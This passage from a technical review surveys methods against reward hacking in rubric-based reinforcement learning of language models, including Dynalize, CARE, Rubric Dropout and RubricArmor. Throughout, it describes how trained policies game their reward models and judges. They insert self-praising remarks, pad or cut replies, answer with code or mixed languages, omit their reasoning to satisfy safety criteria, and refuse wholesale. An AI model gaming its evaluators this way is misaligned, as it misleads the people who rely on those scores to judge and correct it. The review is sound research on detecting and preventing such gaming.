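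Without penalties, MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward-model score kept climbing, but with Dynalize the MindEval scores stayed high. The proposer found 13 penalties in this run. Some matched those found with single replies, including the penalties for stacked questions and for questions that offer ready-made options.

In these conversations, the team counted each distinct penalty once per rollout, however many replies triggered it. This discourages occasional use of a hack more than repeated use, although repetition is the main problem. Suppose a hack adds 0.6 points to the score of any reply that contains it. If it appears in one reply out of four, it raises the average by 0.15, and the 0.5 penalty leaves a net loss of 0.35. If it appears in all four, it raises the average by 0.6, and the same penalty leaves a net gain of 0.1. Deducting the penalty from the score of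 every reply that triggers it, before averaging, would remove this effect.

The other idea was to repair the reward model itself, which the team could do because they had a list of hacks and thousands of rollouts that contained them. They built about 15,000 new preference pairs, each from two responses to the same prompt. The preferred response triggered no penalty and had a reward-model score in the top quarter, and the rejected one triggered at least one penalty. They then trained a new reward model on these pairs and the roughly 30,000 original ones.

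Accuracy on the test set rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%, and the new reward model was just as open to exploitation, in that MindEval scores rose and then fell while its own score kept rising. Dynalize again did better than the reward model alone.

Judging by their descriptions, the 15 penalties from this run overlap with the earlier ones more than Baldo and colleagues imply by calling them mostly different. Both lists include a penalty titled "Stacked multi-part questions", and at least five other new penalties have close counterparts in the old list, including those against lecturing on clinical evidence and against repeating the patient's words before asking a question. Retraining may have made the old hacks rarer without eliminating them, but the team did not report how often each hack occurred under the new reward model.

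The proposer wrote a penalty for a new hack, curt replies such as "Night." that end a conversation without any warmth. Most of the original penalties were for forms of wordiness, so the new pairs probably taught the reward model to favour short replies, and as a result the policy learned to make its replies too short.

Other researchers have had more success improving reward models. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) added examples designed to fool the reward model to its training data, and the policy then kept improving for two to three times as many steps. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), policies trained with hardened reward models won more approval from a judge while drifting less from the original model. *RewardExplainer* (2026) is closest to the Dynalize experiment because it identifies a reward model's biases and then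 fine-tunes the model against them. This improved results on benchmarks of reward-model bias, but Dynalize's retrained model shows that accuracy on a fixed test set can reveal little about which flaws a policy will find.

Baldo and colleagues retrained only once, with pairs selected in one particular way. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) repeated the cycle of training a policy and updating its reward model. Over-optimisation shrank with each round, but the gains began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared. These results suggest that a better reward model delays hacking and that it is still useful to have a way to notice new hacks during training. Dynalize also avoids restarting the policy's training after each repair.

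### What 32 rollouts can reveal

How early Dynalize notices a hack depends first of all on sampling. Suppose that a share $p$ of all rollouts contains the hack, that rollouts are independent, and that the proposer recognises the hack whenever it sees it. The chance that at least one of the two rollouts from a group contains it is $q = 1-(1-p)^2$. A candidate needs evidence from at least two of the 16 groups, which has the probability

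$$P = 1 - (1-q)^{16} - 16\,q\,(1-q)^{15}$$

The second term on the right is the chance that no group contains the hack, and the third is the chance that exactly one does. Since a round takes place every five steps, the result also gives an average waiting time for a hack that stays at the same level:

| Share of rollouts with the hack | Chance of detection per round | Average wait in training steps |
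|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 127 |
| 2% | 13% | 38 |
| 5% | 47% | 11 |
| 10% | 84% | 6 |
| 20% | 99% | 5 |

A rare hack can thus go undetected for more than half of a 200-step run, while one that has reached a tenth of all rollouts should be detected almost at once. This is adequate for hacks like the "Okay" opening, which spread to most replies, but less so for a rare but serious fault, such as dangerous advice that the reward model scores highly. The two-group requirement is meant to exclude one-off oddities, but it also makes rare faults harder to catch.

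These figures are optimistic because many hacks appear mainly on certain prompts, which makes them harder to find. If a hack appears in every response to 5% of prompts and in no others, the overall share is still 5%, but the chance of detection per round falls from 47% to 19%. The proposer must also cite higher-scored responses as evidence, so rollouts that contain the hack but score below their group's average do not count. Only one penalty can be added per round, so penalizing several hacks that emerge together takes several rounds.

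At the other extreme, a hack can become too common to stand out. The proposer's instructions are to find faults that higher-scored responses have and lower-scored ones lack. Once nearly every story contains "galactic", whatever its score, a proposer that follows the instructions strictly would ignore the word, even though anyone who read ten stories would notice it.

No real proposer is a perfect reader either, and Baldo and colleagues did not measure how many hacks GLM 5.2 missed or how many of its penalties were mistaken. That would have required rollouts with independently known hacks, like those Wang and colleagues used to test their detection agent. The list of penalties cannot replace such a test. The proposer's instructions already mention excessive length, stacked questions and stock openings as typical hacks, so it found these partly because it was told to look for them. Other hacks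 it found were not in the instructions, such as a story villain giving up a lifelong conviction after one short speech, and these are better evidence that the proposer can discover new hacks.

Some penalties may also punish good counselling. One applies when the counsellor turns to future plans after the patient has talked about the present or recent past, but a human therapist might have good reason to do this. The judge can also make mistakes, and its error rate on these penalties is unknown. The habits it still flagged at a low rate at the end of training could be real or false alarms. False alarms also keep a penalty in the buffer, because one positive verdict among the sampled rollouts is enough. In coding tasks, *Steering RL Training* found that less accurate monitors could still curb reward hacking but tended to make the policy worse at coding.

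### Acting after the fact

Better sampling and a better proposer would shorten the delay but not remove it. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can find only what the policy has already written across several rollouts, so it cannot prevent a hack from starting. By the time a penalty takes effect, training has already reinforced the behaviour for a while, and the policy has to unlearn it. OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu share this limit because they also derive new criteria from rollouts.

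The delay does more harm when it extends beyond a single training run. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company removed the reward responsible for the goblins and filtered its training data for words naming such creatures. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and employees noticed the same fondness for goblins when they began testing it.

Baldo and colleagues suggest looking for signs of a hack in the model's internal representations before it shows in the text, though they have not tried this. They also acknowledge that having a judge check every rollout takes extra compute, even though the proposer runs in the background, and that each experiment covered a single task with similar prompts. Developers often train on many tasks at once, so a hack confined to one task would make up a smaller share of all rollouts, and a random sample of 32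 would be less likely to contain it twice.

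## Prohibitions that cancel the reward: vetoes in CARE and earlier systems

Dynalize subtracts half a point per penalty, so a hack that gains more than that still raises the score. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns of the same problem in AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write programs and improve them against a numerical score. If developers subtract a penalty for breaking a constraint, programs that ignore the constraint may still score higher overall. Google advises raising the penalty substantially and, if that isn't enough, adding to the problem description that solutions violating the constraint are "invalid regardless of score".

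This second remedy is a veto in words. *CARE* builds one into the reward itself:

$$r_{\text{veto}} = \bar{g}\,\prod_{k\,\in\,\text{anti-hack}} g_k$$

Here $g_k$ is the judge's verdict on criterion $k$ (1 or 0), and $\bar{g}$ is the average over all criteria, including the anti-hack ones. Violating any anti-hack criterion makes the product zero.

Suppose a rubric has four ordinary criteria and one anti-hack criterion. A hacking response meets all four ordinary criteria, and an honest one meets two. Averaging the five criteria gives the hack 0.8 and the honest response 0.6. With the veto, the hack scores 0 and the honest response keeps its 0.6. The veto doesn't require anyone to estimate how much the hack is worth, but it works only if the judge notices the hack.

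### Forerunners in 2025

Two earlier systems used similar vetoes, which their developers wrote after seeing their own training runs go wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes Rubicon, a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B trained on open-ended tasks. In the first runs, which covered only a few abilities, the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The reward spiked without any real improvement, and further training became useless.

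The Rubicon team examined rollouts with abnormally high rewards, sorted the recurring tricks into categories and wrote a separate rubric against them, which they applied in all later stages of training. They give such a rubric as their example of a criterion whose failure can cancel the rewards for everything else. They report that training then ran longer and more stably, but they give no figure for this change alone, and Rubicon's average gain of 5.2 points on seven benchmarks reflects the whole method. Searching among abnormally high rewards is also more likely to find hacks that cause spikes than hacks that raise the reward gradually.

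In *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), the hacks have names. The team, mostly at Meta, trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. The policy began to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge. The team added the same two criteria to every rubric:

- The response is clean, without odd artifacts such as wordy self-evaluation.
- The response is complete, so that its last sentence is not cut off.

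The reward was 1 if the judge passed every criterion and 0 otherwise, so every criterion in the rubric, including these two, acted as a veto.

In a published example, a teacher asks for five jokes about numbers, about half of them mentioning fruit or vegetables. Without the two criteria, the policy adds notes after most of the jokes saying which requirements they meet, then prints a revised set. With the criteria, it writes only the five jokes, but all five mention fruit or vegetables. The criteria removed the self-promoting notes but did not make the policy follow the instruction.

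He and colleagues claim that the two criteria fully solved the problem, but they support this with examples rather than a count of how often self-praise occurred. They had also fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts, which raised its agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728 (F1, where 1 is perfect). With the original judge, the policy repeatedly rewrote a party invitation while commenting on its exclamation marks.

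Their test does not clearly show that the all-or-nothing reward is better. It scored 58.1 on their benchmark, compared with 53.6 for a proportional reward, which equals the share of criteria met. But the benchmark favours the all-or-nothing reward because it also counts a response as successful only if it meets every criterion. On multi-turn conversations, the proportional reward scored 8 points higher. A mixture of the two has a reported average of 55.7, but its three component scores average 52.8, which would put it last.

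### How CARE writes a prohibition

*CARE* automatically turns observed hacks into vetoes. Before training, GPT-4.1 answers every prompt given the rubric. This answer, called the anchor, is an example of meeting the criteria honestly. Two other models checked 10,000 candidate anchors and both accepted 93.8% of them. The training set contains only prompts whose anchors both models accepted.

During training, the policy writes 16 responses to each prompt. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compares the highest-scoring response with the anchor. It looks for hacks only among the criteria that the response has met, since the others earned it nothing. What happens next depends on its verdict:

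- If the response satisfies the wording of a criterion but not its purpose, the adaptive branch rewrites the criterion or adds a new one. In either case, the result becomes a veto.
- If the judge finds no hack, the chase branch looks for the largest difference in quality and turns it into an ordinary criterion.

One prompt asked for a sports broadcast script, and the rubric checked only that the output was a script. The policy returned Python code, which the rubric rewarded because "script" was ambiguous. DR Tulu's policy had also written code instead of prose, but the initial criterion in that case did not reward it. The adaptive branch added a criterion requiring a broadcast script, not a programming script. In another case, the policy answered an Arabic prompt in a mixture of Arabic, Chinese characters and symbols, and the new criterion required a response only in Arabic.

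Because the anchor comes from another model, the judge can recognise a hack even if all 16 responses contain it. DR Tulu's rubric writer has no such reference, since it compares current responses only with one another. But the judge may still miss a bad habit that GPT-4.1 shares with the policy. The judge's instructions also state that a difference in length or style is not a hack, so the adaptive branch may ignore much of the padding that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

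A new criterion applies only to the prompt that led to it, starting the next time that prompt appears, about 94 steps later. In a run of 300 steps, each prompt appears roughly three times, so a prohibition written at the first appearance can affect two later groups of responses, and one written at the third has no effect.

A mistaken veto can cancel a good answer's reward, so the team had Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 audit the adaptive branch's decisions. Both models agreed with the reported hack in 95.2% of cases and both rejected it in 4.3%. When the judge worked without the anchor, both agreed in only 65.3% of cases and both rejected the hack in 17.6%. Human checks of 200 cases found a similar gap, with 99.1% of reported hacks confirmed with the anchor and 67.1% without it. These figures measure whether reported hacks were real, not how many hacks the judge missed.

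### What the veto contributed

The ablations switch parts of the method off. InfoBench and FollowBench test how well a model follows detailed instructions. All rows below start from Qwen2.5-7B-Base:

| Training method | Arena-Hard | InfoBench | FollowBench (strict score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 | 62.8 |
| Static rubric with two general anti-hack criteria | 2.4 | 82.0 | 64.9 |
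| Adaptive branch, no anchor | 4.4 | 77.4 | 59.3 |
| Adaptive branch, anti-hack criteria averaged | 3.4 | 80.8 | 63.4 |
| Adaptive branch with veto | 5.3 | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| Chase branch only | 9.3 | 81.1 | 65.2 |
| Both branches (CARE) | 10.7 | 83.9 | 68.5 |

Replacing the average with a veto improved the three scores by 1.9, 2.1 and 1.0 points. Removing the anchor lowered both instruction-following scores by more than the veto had raised them, leaving them below the static rubric's scores. On these benchmarks, a veto based on unreliable detection therefore did worse than adding no new prohibitions.

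The comparison doesn't show that a veto is better than a penalty in general. The averaged version weights an anti-hack criterion the same as any other, so with five criteria a violation lowers the reward by 0.2. Nobody tested a heavier penalty. The two general criteria, which need no detection during training, also did slightly better on FollowBench than the adaptive branch with its veto.

The team also had Gemini 3 Pro compare the policy's responses with the anchors throughout training. With the static rubric, the policy's win rate peaked around step 100 and then declined. With the two general criteria added, the decline began around step 220. Full CARE had a win rate of 24% at step 100 and finished at 45% to 47%. The adaptive branch alone held its win rate fairly steady but finished 23 points lower, roughly where full CARE had been at step 100. With the chase branch alone, the win rate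 rose quickly and fell after step 200. The vetoes thus seem to have done more to prevent decline than to produce improvement, and sustained growth required both branches.

Three repetitions of the full method gave nearly the same results. The policy's win rate against Qwen3-8B-Thinking, which had no part in training, rose from 16% to 69%, so the gains don't just reflect growing similarity to the anchors. However, *CARE* doesn't report how often any hack occurred with and without its prohibition. Each training step also took 41% longer.

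### How many hacks a judge must catch

A penalty and a veto both depend on two rates. The catch rate $c$ is the share of hacking responses that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate $f$ is the share of honest responses that it flags by mistake. Let an honest response score $S$ and let the hack add $D$. With a penalty of $L$, the average rewards are:

$$\text{honest: } S - fL \qquad\qquad \text{hack: } S + D - cL$$

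The honest response comes out ahead if

$$L\,(c - f) > D$$

If a hack adds 0.2 to the reward and the judge wrongly flags 5% of honest responses, a penalty of 0.5 deters the hack only if the judge catches more than 45% of hacks. A penalty of 0.2 fails even if the judge catches every hack, because honest responses sometimes receive it too.

With a veto, a flagged response keeps nothing. The average rewards are $(1-f)S$ for the honest response and $(1-c)(S+D)$ for the hack, so the honest one comes out ahead if

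$$c > 1 - \frac{(1-f)\,S}{S + D}$$

For an honest score of 0.5, the right-hand side is 1 − (0.95 × 0.5)/0.7, or about 32%. A judge that misses two thirds of the hacks could therefore still make honesty pay. But the threshold depends on how well the policy can score honestly:

| Honest score | Catch rate needed with a veto | Catch rate needed with a penalty of 0.5 | Average cost of false alarms, veto | Average cost of false alarms, penalty |
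|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 68% | 45% | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 0.2 | 53% | 45% | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 45% | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 0.8 | 24% | 45% | 0.040 | 0.025 |

A veto can only remove the reward a response has earned. On a hard prompt where an honest response scores 0.1 and a hack would earn 0.3, a caught hack loses only that 0.3, so the judge has to catch more than two thirds of hacks to make honesty the better choice on average. If honest responses score 0, a veto can never make honesty the better choice, because any undetected hack still scores higher. The veto is therefore weakest on prompts the policy cannot yet solve, where the incentive to hack is strongest.

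Training changes the catch rate, which the formulas treat as fixed. The policy is rewarded for the variants of a hack that the judge misses, so these become more common and the catch rate falls. Mahmoud and colleagues saw this happen with a weak judge, whose errors made up a growing share of the new credits it gave. A judge that starts by catching 40% of hacks could drop below the 32% threshold without any change in the rubric. *CARE*'s audit doesn't show whether its judge stayed above such a threshold, because it checked the decisions to add prohibitions and not the later verdicts on individual responses.

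When every response to a prompt contains the hack, a penalty cancels out, as in DR Tulu, and GRPO still reinforces the best response, including its hack. A veto stops that prompt from reinforcing the hack further, but the policy also learns nothing else from the prompt.

### What false alarms do to honest answers

An average cost of 0.025 sounds harmless, but a false alarm falls on one response at a time. Take four honest answers, and suppose that the judge wrongly flags the best one:

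| Honest score | Advantage without a false alarm | Advantage with a penalty of 0.2 on the best | Advantage with a veto on the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +1.34 | +0.90 | −1.45 |
| 0.7 | +0.45 | +0.90 | +1.26 |
| 0.5 | −0.45 | −0.30 | +0.48 |
| 0.3 | −1.34 | −1.51 | −0.29 |

The small penalty ties the best answer with the second best, while the veto ranks it last of the four, so training lowers its probability. If the judge's errors are independent, a 5% false-alarm rate means it will wrongly flag at least one response in 56% of groups of 16 honest responses.

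Random errors of this kind partly cancel out over many prompts, but systematic ones do not. For example, a correct Arabic answer might need to include a drug name or a line of code in Latin letters. A judge that applied the Arabic-only criterion literally would flag every such answer, and the policy would learn to leave these terms out even where the user needs them.

Each additional veto adds false alarms. If each has a 5% false-alarm rate and errors are again independent, an honest response passes five vetoes 77% of the time and ten vetoes 60%. The all-or-nothing reward of He and colleagues is especially vulnerable because it makes every criterion a veto. With eight criteria, a response that meets them all would still receive no reward about a third of the time.

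Vetoes are safer where a program can check the rule exactly. For AlphaEvolve, Google Cloud recommends parsing each evolved program and returning no score if it contains functions that could give access to the system or the evaluator. The check may reject some harmless programs, but it returns the same result every time, so developers can test it before they rely on it.

Another way to limit the damage is to cancel only part of the reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, which sorts a rubric's criteria into two to five groups, such as the stages of a medical consultation. A response earns a group's points only if it meets all the group's criteria and avoids a named failure, such as delaying urgent care. A false alarm then removes only that group's points.

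The researchers tested the incentive before training by adding a needless, risky medical test to the untrained model's answers. The ordinary reward rose by only 0.3 points, while ProRubric's fell by 5.8. After training with ProRubric, appropriateness was 36.8, 10.8 points higher than with the ordinary reward but still well below the untrained model's score. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss from ordinary training, so most of ProRubric's gain seems to come from the grouping and not from its failure clauses. The generator model writes these clauses before training, so they can cover only failures it foresees.

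### Shortcuts around a prohibition

A policy can avoid violating a rule by doing less of whatever the rule applies to. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained tool-using agents with a rubric that has dimensions for tool choice, tool inputs, the final reply and helpfulness. Some safety criteria are strict, meaning that one violation gives the whole dimension a penalty score.

The team identified a shortcut in which the policy omits its reasoning to satisfy the safety constraints. They added a second prohibition, which subtracts 0.6 if the reasoning in the final response is empty. On a scale from −1 to 1, a response with a perfect rubric score but no reasoning therefore earns 0.4. However, a single meaningless sentence would be enough to avoid the penalty, and it would be of little use to developers who read an agent's reasoning to check for hacks.

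An agent might also exploit the reward by not finishing. If it runs out of its token budget first, it receives a fixed −0.5, but if it finishes, it can score as low as −1, or −1.6 without reasoning. On prompts where the policy's expected score for finishing is below −0.5, it would score better by never finishing. Loye and colleagues don't report that this happened, and a lower fixed score would remove the incentive.

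Their results include a possible case of a policy doing too little. As a baseline, they used a simpler reward that multiplies yes-or-no conditions. For a harmful request, the agent had to finish, refuse and call no tools, and failing any of these conditions cancelled the reward. Harmful requests made up 85% of the training data, so an agent that always refused and never used a tool could collect most of the available reward.

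On GLM-4.7-Flash, one of three models tested, this baseline reduced the average risk score from 37.1% to 24.6%, compared with 28.2% under the RUBAS reward. But accuracy on an ordinary tool-use benchmark fell from 68.4% to zero, and two more training runs collapsed. A comparison based only on safety scores would therefore have ranked a model that could no longer use its tools above the one trained with RUBAS. The cause may have been unstable training rather than a learned strategy, since the collapsed models often just repeated text, and the two Qwen models kept an accuracy above 80% under the same reward.

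With the full RUBAS reward, Qwen3-8B's average risk fell from 52.7% to 15.9%, while its tool-use accuracy fell only from 83.7% to 79.5%. The helpfulness reward gives the policy an incentive to act, which prohibitions alone do not provide.

### Paying for the rubric only when the answer is right

The condition for a reward can also be something the response must achieve. *LongTraceRL* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer questions that require linking eight facts scattered across very long texts. Each question has a known answer and a list of the people, places and other entities along the correct chain of reasoning. The rubric score $r_{\text{rubric}}$ is the share of these entities that the response mentions, relative to the best response in the group.

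A policy could raise this score by naming every entity in the text. The team therefore granted the rubric reward only to responses with the correct final answer:

$$r = \begin{cases} 0.7 + 0.3\, r_{\text{rubric}} & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Under this condition, listing the entities earns nothing unless the answer is right. Without the condition, a wrong answer that listed them all would earn 0.3. The judge can apply it without recognising the hack, because it only has to compare a short answer with the known one. That is much easier than deciding whether a response is disguised self-evaluation.

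Qwen3-4B-Thinking averaged 53.3 on five benchmarks before training, 57.1 after training without the condition, and 59.0 after training with it. The policy trained with the condition scored about five points higher than the other on two of the benchmarks, but 1.4 points lower on a third. Lin and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, so the comparison doesn't show how either policy would have performed with longer training.

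The training curves only partly support their explanation. Without the condition, the combined reward ended higher, although both of its components, the share of correct answers and the rubric score, were lower. The higher total is not in itself a sign of hacking, because removing the condition can raise the reward for the same responses. If half the answers are correct and every response has a rubric score of 0.8, the average reward is 0.47 with the condition and 0.59 without it. The lower share of correct answers is better evidence, because it shows that rewarding entities in wrong answers drew the policy away from answering the questions correctly.

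The condition also helped control length. Responses grew during training until, around step 120, many hit the 32,000-token limit before stating an answer and lost their whole reward. Responses then got shorter for a time before growing again. Correct answers that stay within the limit can still earn more by naming additional entities from the list, whether or not the reasoning uses them. The method also requires a known answer, which most tasks graded with rubrics lack.

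## Changing the rubric without waiting for a hack: Rubric Dropout and RubricArmor

LongTraceRL's condition works without anyone recognising a hack, but it requires a known answer. In August 2026, researchers at Scale AI and several universities proposed *Rubric Dropout*, which works without a recognised hack or a known answer. At every training step, a program ignores a random part of each rubric. The method is named after dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off units in a neural network during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them.

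### One mask for the whole group

The judge still grades every criterion in a single call, so the method adds no judging cost. The program then computes the reward from the criteria it has kept:

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

The mask $m$ contains a 1 for each criterion that counts at this step and a 0 for the rest. At least three criteria always count. The medical rubrics in the experiments averaged about 30 criteria, so a drop rate of 50% removes about 15. The program draws a new mask when the prompt comes up again.

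All 16 responses to a prompt share one mask, so that identical answers get the same score. Suppose instead that each response had its own mask, and that two identical answers to the carbon dioxide question name limewater (+5) and the milky colour (+3) but leave out calcium carbonate (+2). If the first mask drops the calcium carbonate criterion, the first answer scores 8/8, or 1.0. If the second mask drops the colour criterion, the second answer scores 5/7, or 0.71. GRPO would then reinforce the first answer and discourage the second. A shared mask also gives the whole group the same total weight in the denominator, which cancels when GRPO computes the advantages.

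The paper also works out what masking does to a response's lead over the group average, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Let $d_k$ be the number of points by which the response beats the average on criterion $k$. If the program drops each criterion independently with probability $f$, the lead has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k d_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k d_k^2$$

If a response leads by 4 points and each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, its average lead is 2 points, wherever the points come from. If they all come from one criterion, the lead is 4 half of the time and 0 the other half, a standard deviation of 2. If they come from four criteria worth one point each, the standard deviation is 1. Masking therefore makes the training signal noisier for a response that depends on a single criterion, which may slow the learning of tricks aimed at that criterion.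 The team offers this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

Masking shrinks the average lead but never changes its sign, so a hack that raises the full-rubric reward still raises the masked reward on average. Dropout can slow such a hack, but it doesn't train the policy to abandon it.

### A smaller decline

The team trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on the RubricHub data that Mahmoud and colleagues had also used, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the policy's answers on two benchmarks that come with their own rubrics, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much, so it could not supply the training reward.

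The team tracked four measures: the stronger judge's score, the gap between the two judges' scores, the share of criteria that the training judge accepted and the stronger one rejected, and the full-rubric reward on the training prompts. These are the averages for the 8B model over steps 400 to 600, in percent:

| Run | Stronger judge's score | Gap between judges | Wrongly credited criteria | Training reward |
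|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 28.2 | 40.3 | 40.4 | 98.0 |
| Medicine, 30% dropped | 29.2 | 38.7 | 38.9 | 97.8 |
| Medicine, 50% dropped | 30.1 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 97.6 |
| Science, full rubric | 50.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 94.8 |
| Science, 30% dropped | 56.8 | 29.9 | 29.8 | 96.3 |
| Science, 50% dropped | 57.4 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 95.7 |

Dropout had little effect on each run's best score, but it reduced the decline that followed. In science, the score from the stronger judge fell by 21.5 points between its peak near step 200 and step 600 with the full rubric, and by 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped, so about three quarters of the decline remained. Stopping the full-rubric run at its peak would have produced a model that scored 67.5, well above the late average of either dropout run, but finding that peak required the stronger judge.

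The medical gains are small enough to be due to chance. The team trained nearly every configuration only once. The exception was the 4B medical model with 50% dropout, whose two runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The science gains are more convincing because both drop rates helped at all three model sizes, by 2.1 to 7.0 points.

Dropout might also just slow training down, which would delay the decline. The team argues against this by noting that the training reward hardly changed, but at 95% to 98%, the reward is too close to the maximum to be strong evidence. A better check compares the runs at the same level of wrongly credited criteria. At 40% in medicine, the stronger judge's score was 31.3 with half the criteria dropped and 28.5 with the full rubric. At 35% in science, the scores were 52.5 and 50.8. The difference between the runs also persisted when the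 team extended training to two full passes through the data.

In medicine, the team also tested other drop rates. Rates from 20% to 50% did slightly better than the full rubric, while 60% did slightly worse, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. The team also tested a rival method, POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the responses in a group differ. It had the lowest score (27.0) and the most wrongly credited criteria (42.2%) of any medical run at this model size. One possible reason is that responses often differ on a criterion because some of them fool the judge on it. DR Tulu's pruning rule, which favours evolving criteria with a high standard deviation, could have the same weakness. But the POW3R result comes from one run of a simplified version, which scored only 1.2 points below the baseline.

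### What a mask leaves in place

The answers changed roughly as one would expect if dropout discouraged fixed templates. Late in training with the full rubric, responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science response hit the length limit. With dropout, responses stayed more varied. At step 600, by the stronger judge's scoring, science answers met 55.9% of the criteria requiring comparisons with dropout and 41.9% without it. The difference was smaller for criteria requiring examples, at 63.4% with dropout and 59.5% without it.

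Masking criteria does not remove a judge bias that affects all of them. If self-praise makes the judge more lenient throughout, it raises the score whichever half of the rubric is used. In the variance formula, such a hack looks the same as honest improvement, because its gains are spread over many criteria and masking adds little noise to them. The results are consistent with this. Even with half the criteria dropped, the training judge wrongly credited 37.2% of criteria in medicine and 29.5% in science. Almost all its errors were lenient, and at step 600 it wrongly withheld credit on no more than 3.1% of criteria. But the study did not separate general leniency from mistakes on particular criteria.

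A mask also cannot add a missing prohibition. Absence-based criteria held only 8.6% of the weight in the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, and dropping criteria at random leaves that share unchanged on average. On any given step, dropout may remove the few prohibitions a rubric has. For example, one published rubric covers the typical age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Two of its 16 criteria require a short answer that keeps to the age range. Others require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors and the exact phrase "ligament laxity". When the mask removes the two brevity criteria, the remaining ones mostly reward writing more.

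An extension called block dropout never drops one of those two criteria without the other. It groups criteria with similar wording and drops or keeps each group as a unit, so that a near-copy of a dropped criterion can't keep rewarding the same trick. If three criteria repeat one requirement, independent dropout at 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time, while block dropout removes them half of the time. The paper reports that block dropout beats independent dropout in all six combinations of domain and model size, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The team ran each method twice on the 4B medical model, and the largest gain comes from comparing the later runs. In the earlier runs, independent dropout was ahead by 1.1 points.

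Developers could exempt prohibitions from dropout, which the paper mentions but does not test. Judges in the study also never compared answers without a rubric, so the results don't show whether dropout would lessen the reversal that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Missing criteria are what Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find before reinforcement learning begins. Their method, RubricArmor, works on one request at a time:

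1. An initialiser writes a rubric from the user's request.
2. An attacker reads the rubric and writes a complete answer that should pass every criterion and still fail the request. It also describes the defect.
3. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, grades the answer. The attack goes ahead only if the answer passes every criterion.
4. A quality judge, which sees neither the rubric nor the scores, decides whether the defect is real and does substantial harm.
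5. A repair agent makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch the defect.
6. The judge grades the answer again. The program accepts the change if the answer now fails a criterion and a review agent approves.

The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is used for every role except the judge. In one example, the user asks for the capital of France, and the attacker correctly answers Paris but says the city is in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital, so the repair adds a criterion that catches the error about the continent.

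The team measured rubric quality by how often a rubric identified the better answer in pairs where one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics did so 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the initial rubrics and 74.0% for ChasingTail, which refines rubrics by comparing good answers. The repairs hardly lengthened the rubrics, which grew from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on one benchmark.

Writing out the flawed answer was important. When the attacker only described possible defects, accuracy was 71.7%, and on two of the nine sets of pairs it was lower than with the unrepaired rubrics. So criteria against unconfirmed faults can do more harm than good, as they did in *CARE* without the anchor.

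Yang and colleagues then used the rubrics to train three small models on 2,000 real user requests. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the win rates were:

| Rubrics used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 27.7 | 28.9 | 50.8 | 53.5 |
| Initial rubrics | 32.9 | 30.2 | 52.0 | 54.1 |
| ChasingTail | 40.0 | 31.9 | 56.7 | 55.0 |
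| RubricArmor | 39.6 | 33.6 | 56.7 | 56.6 |

RubricArmor led on 13 of the 15 combinations of model and measure. It raised this model's average on HealthBench-Hard from 28.9 to 32.2. However, the team set negative scores to zero before averaging, which hides how bad the worst answers were.

RubricArmor led whenever a benchmark controlled for length or style, which Yang and colleagues see as indirect evidence that it reduces reward hacking. They didn't count any hacks, though, and RubricArmor's gain on AlpacaEval shrinks from 11.9 points to 4.7 after controlling for length.

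RubricArmor's training was also short, at about 47 updates for three passes through the data with 128 requests per batch. In *Rubric Dropout*, the stronger judge's scores for the 8B model peaked only after 200 steps or more. Steps aren't strictly comparable between set-ups, but the RubricArmor runs probably ended before the policies had been optimized much against the repaired rubrics.

### Rubrics for tasks that cannot be done

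In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how often an attacker can defeat unrepaired rubrics. They gave eleven language models a question and a few documents and asked each model to write a rubric, without mentioning that the documents could not support the requested answer.

One task is to give a single definitive probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents contain no trials on preventing infection and give no such probability, so an honest answer explains why there is no basis for one. One model's rubric gave full marks on prevention for the answer "0.0%", which wrongly treats missing evidence as proof that the drug never works. An attacker who followed the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

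Each task comes with an honest answer and a certificate that lists which claims an answer may and may not make. A rubric counts as exploited if an oracle model finds that the attacker's answer violates the certificate and that answer still scores at least as high as the honest one. Claude Opus 5 served as both attacker and oracle, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge.

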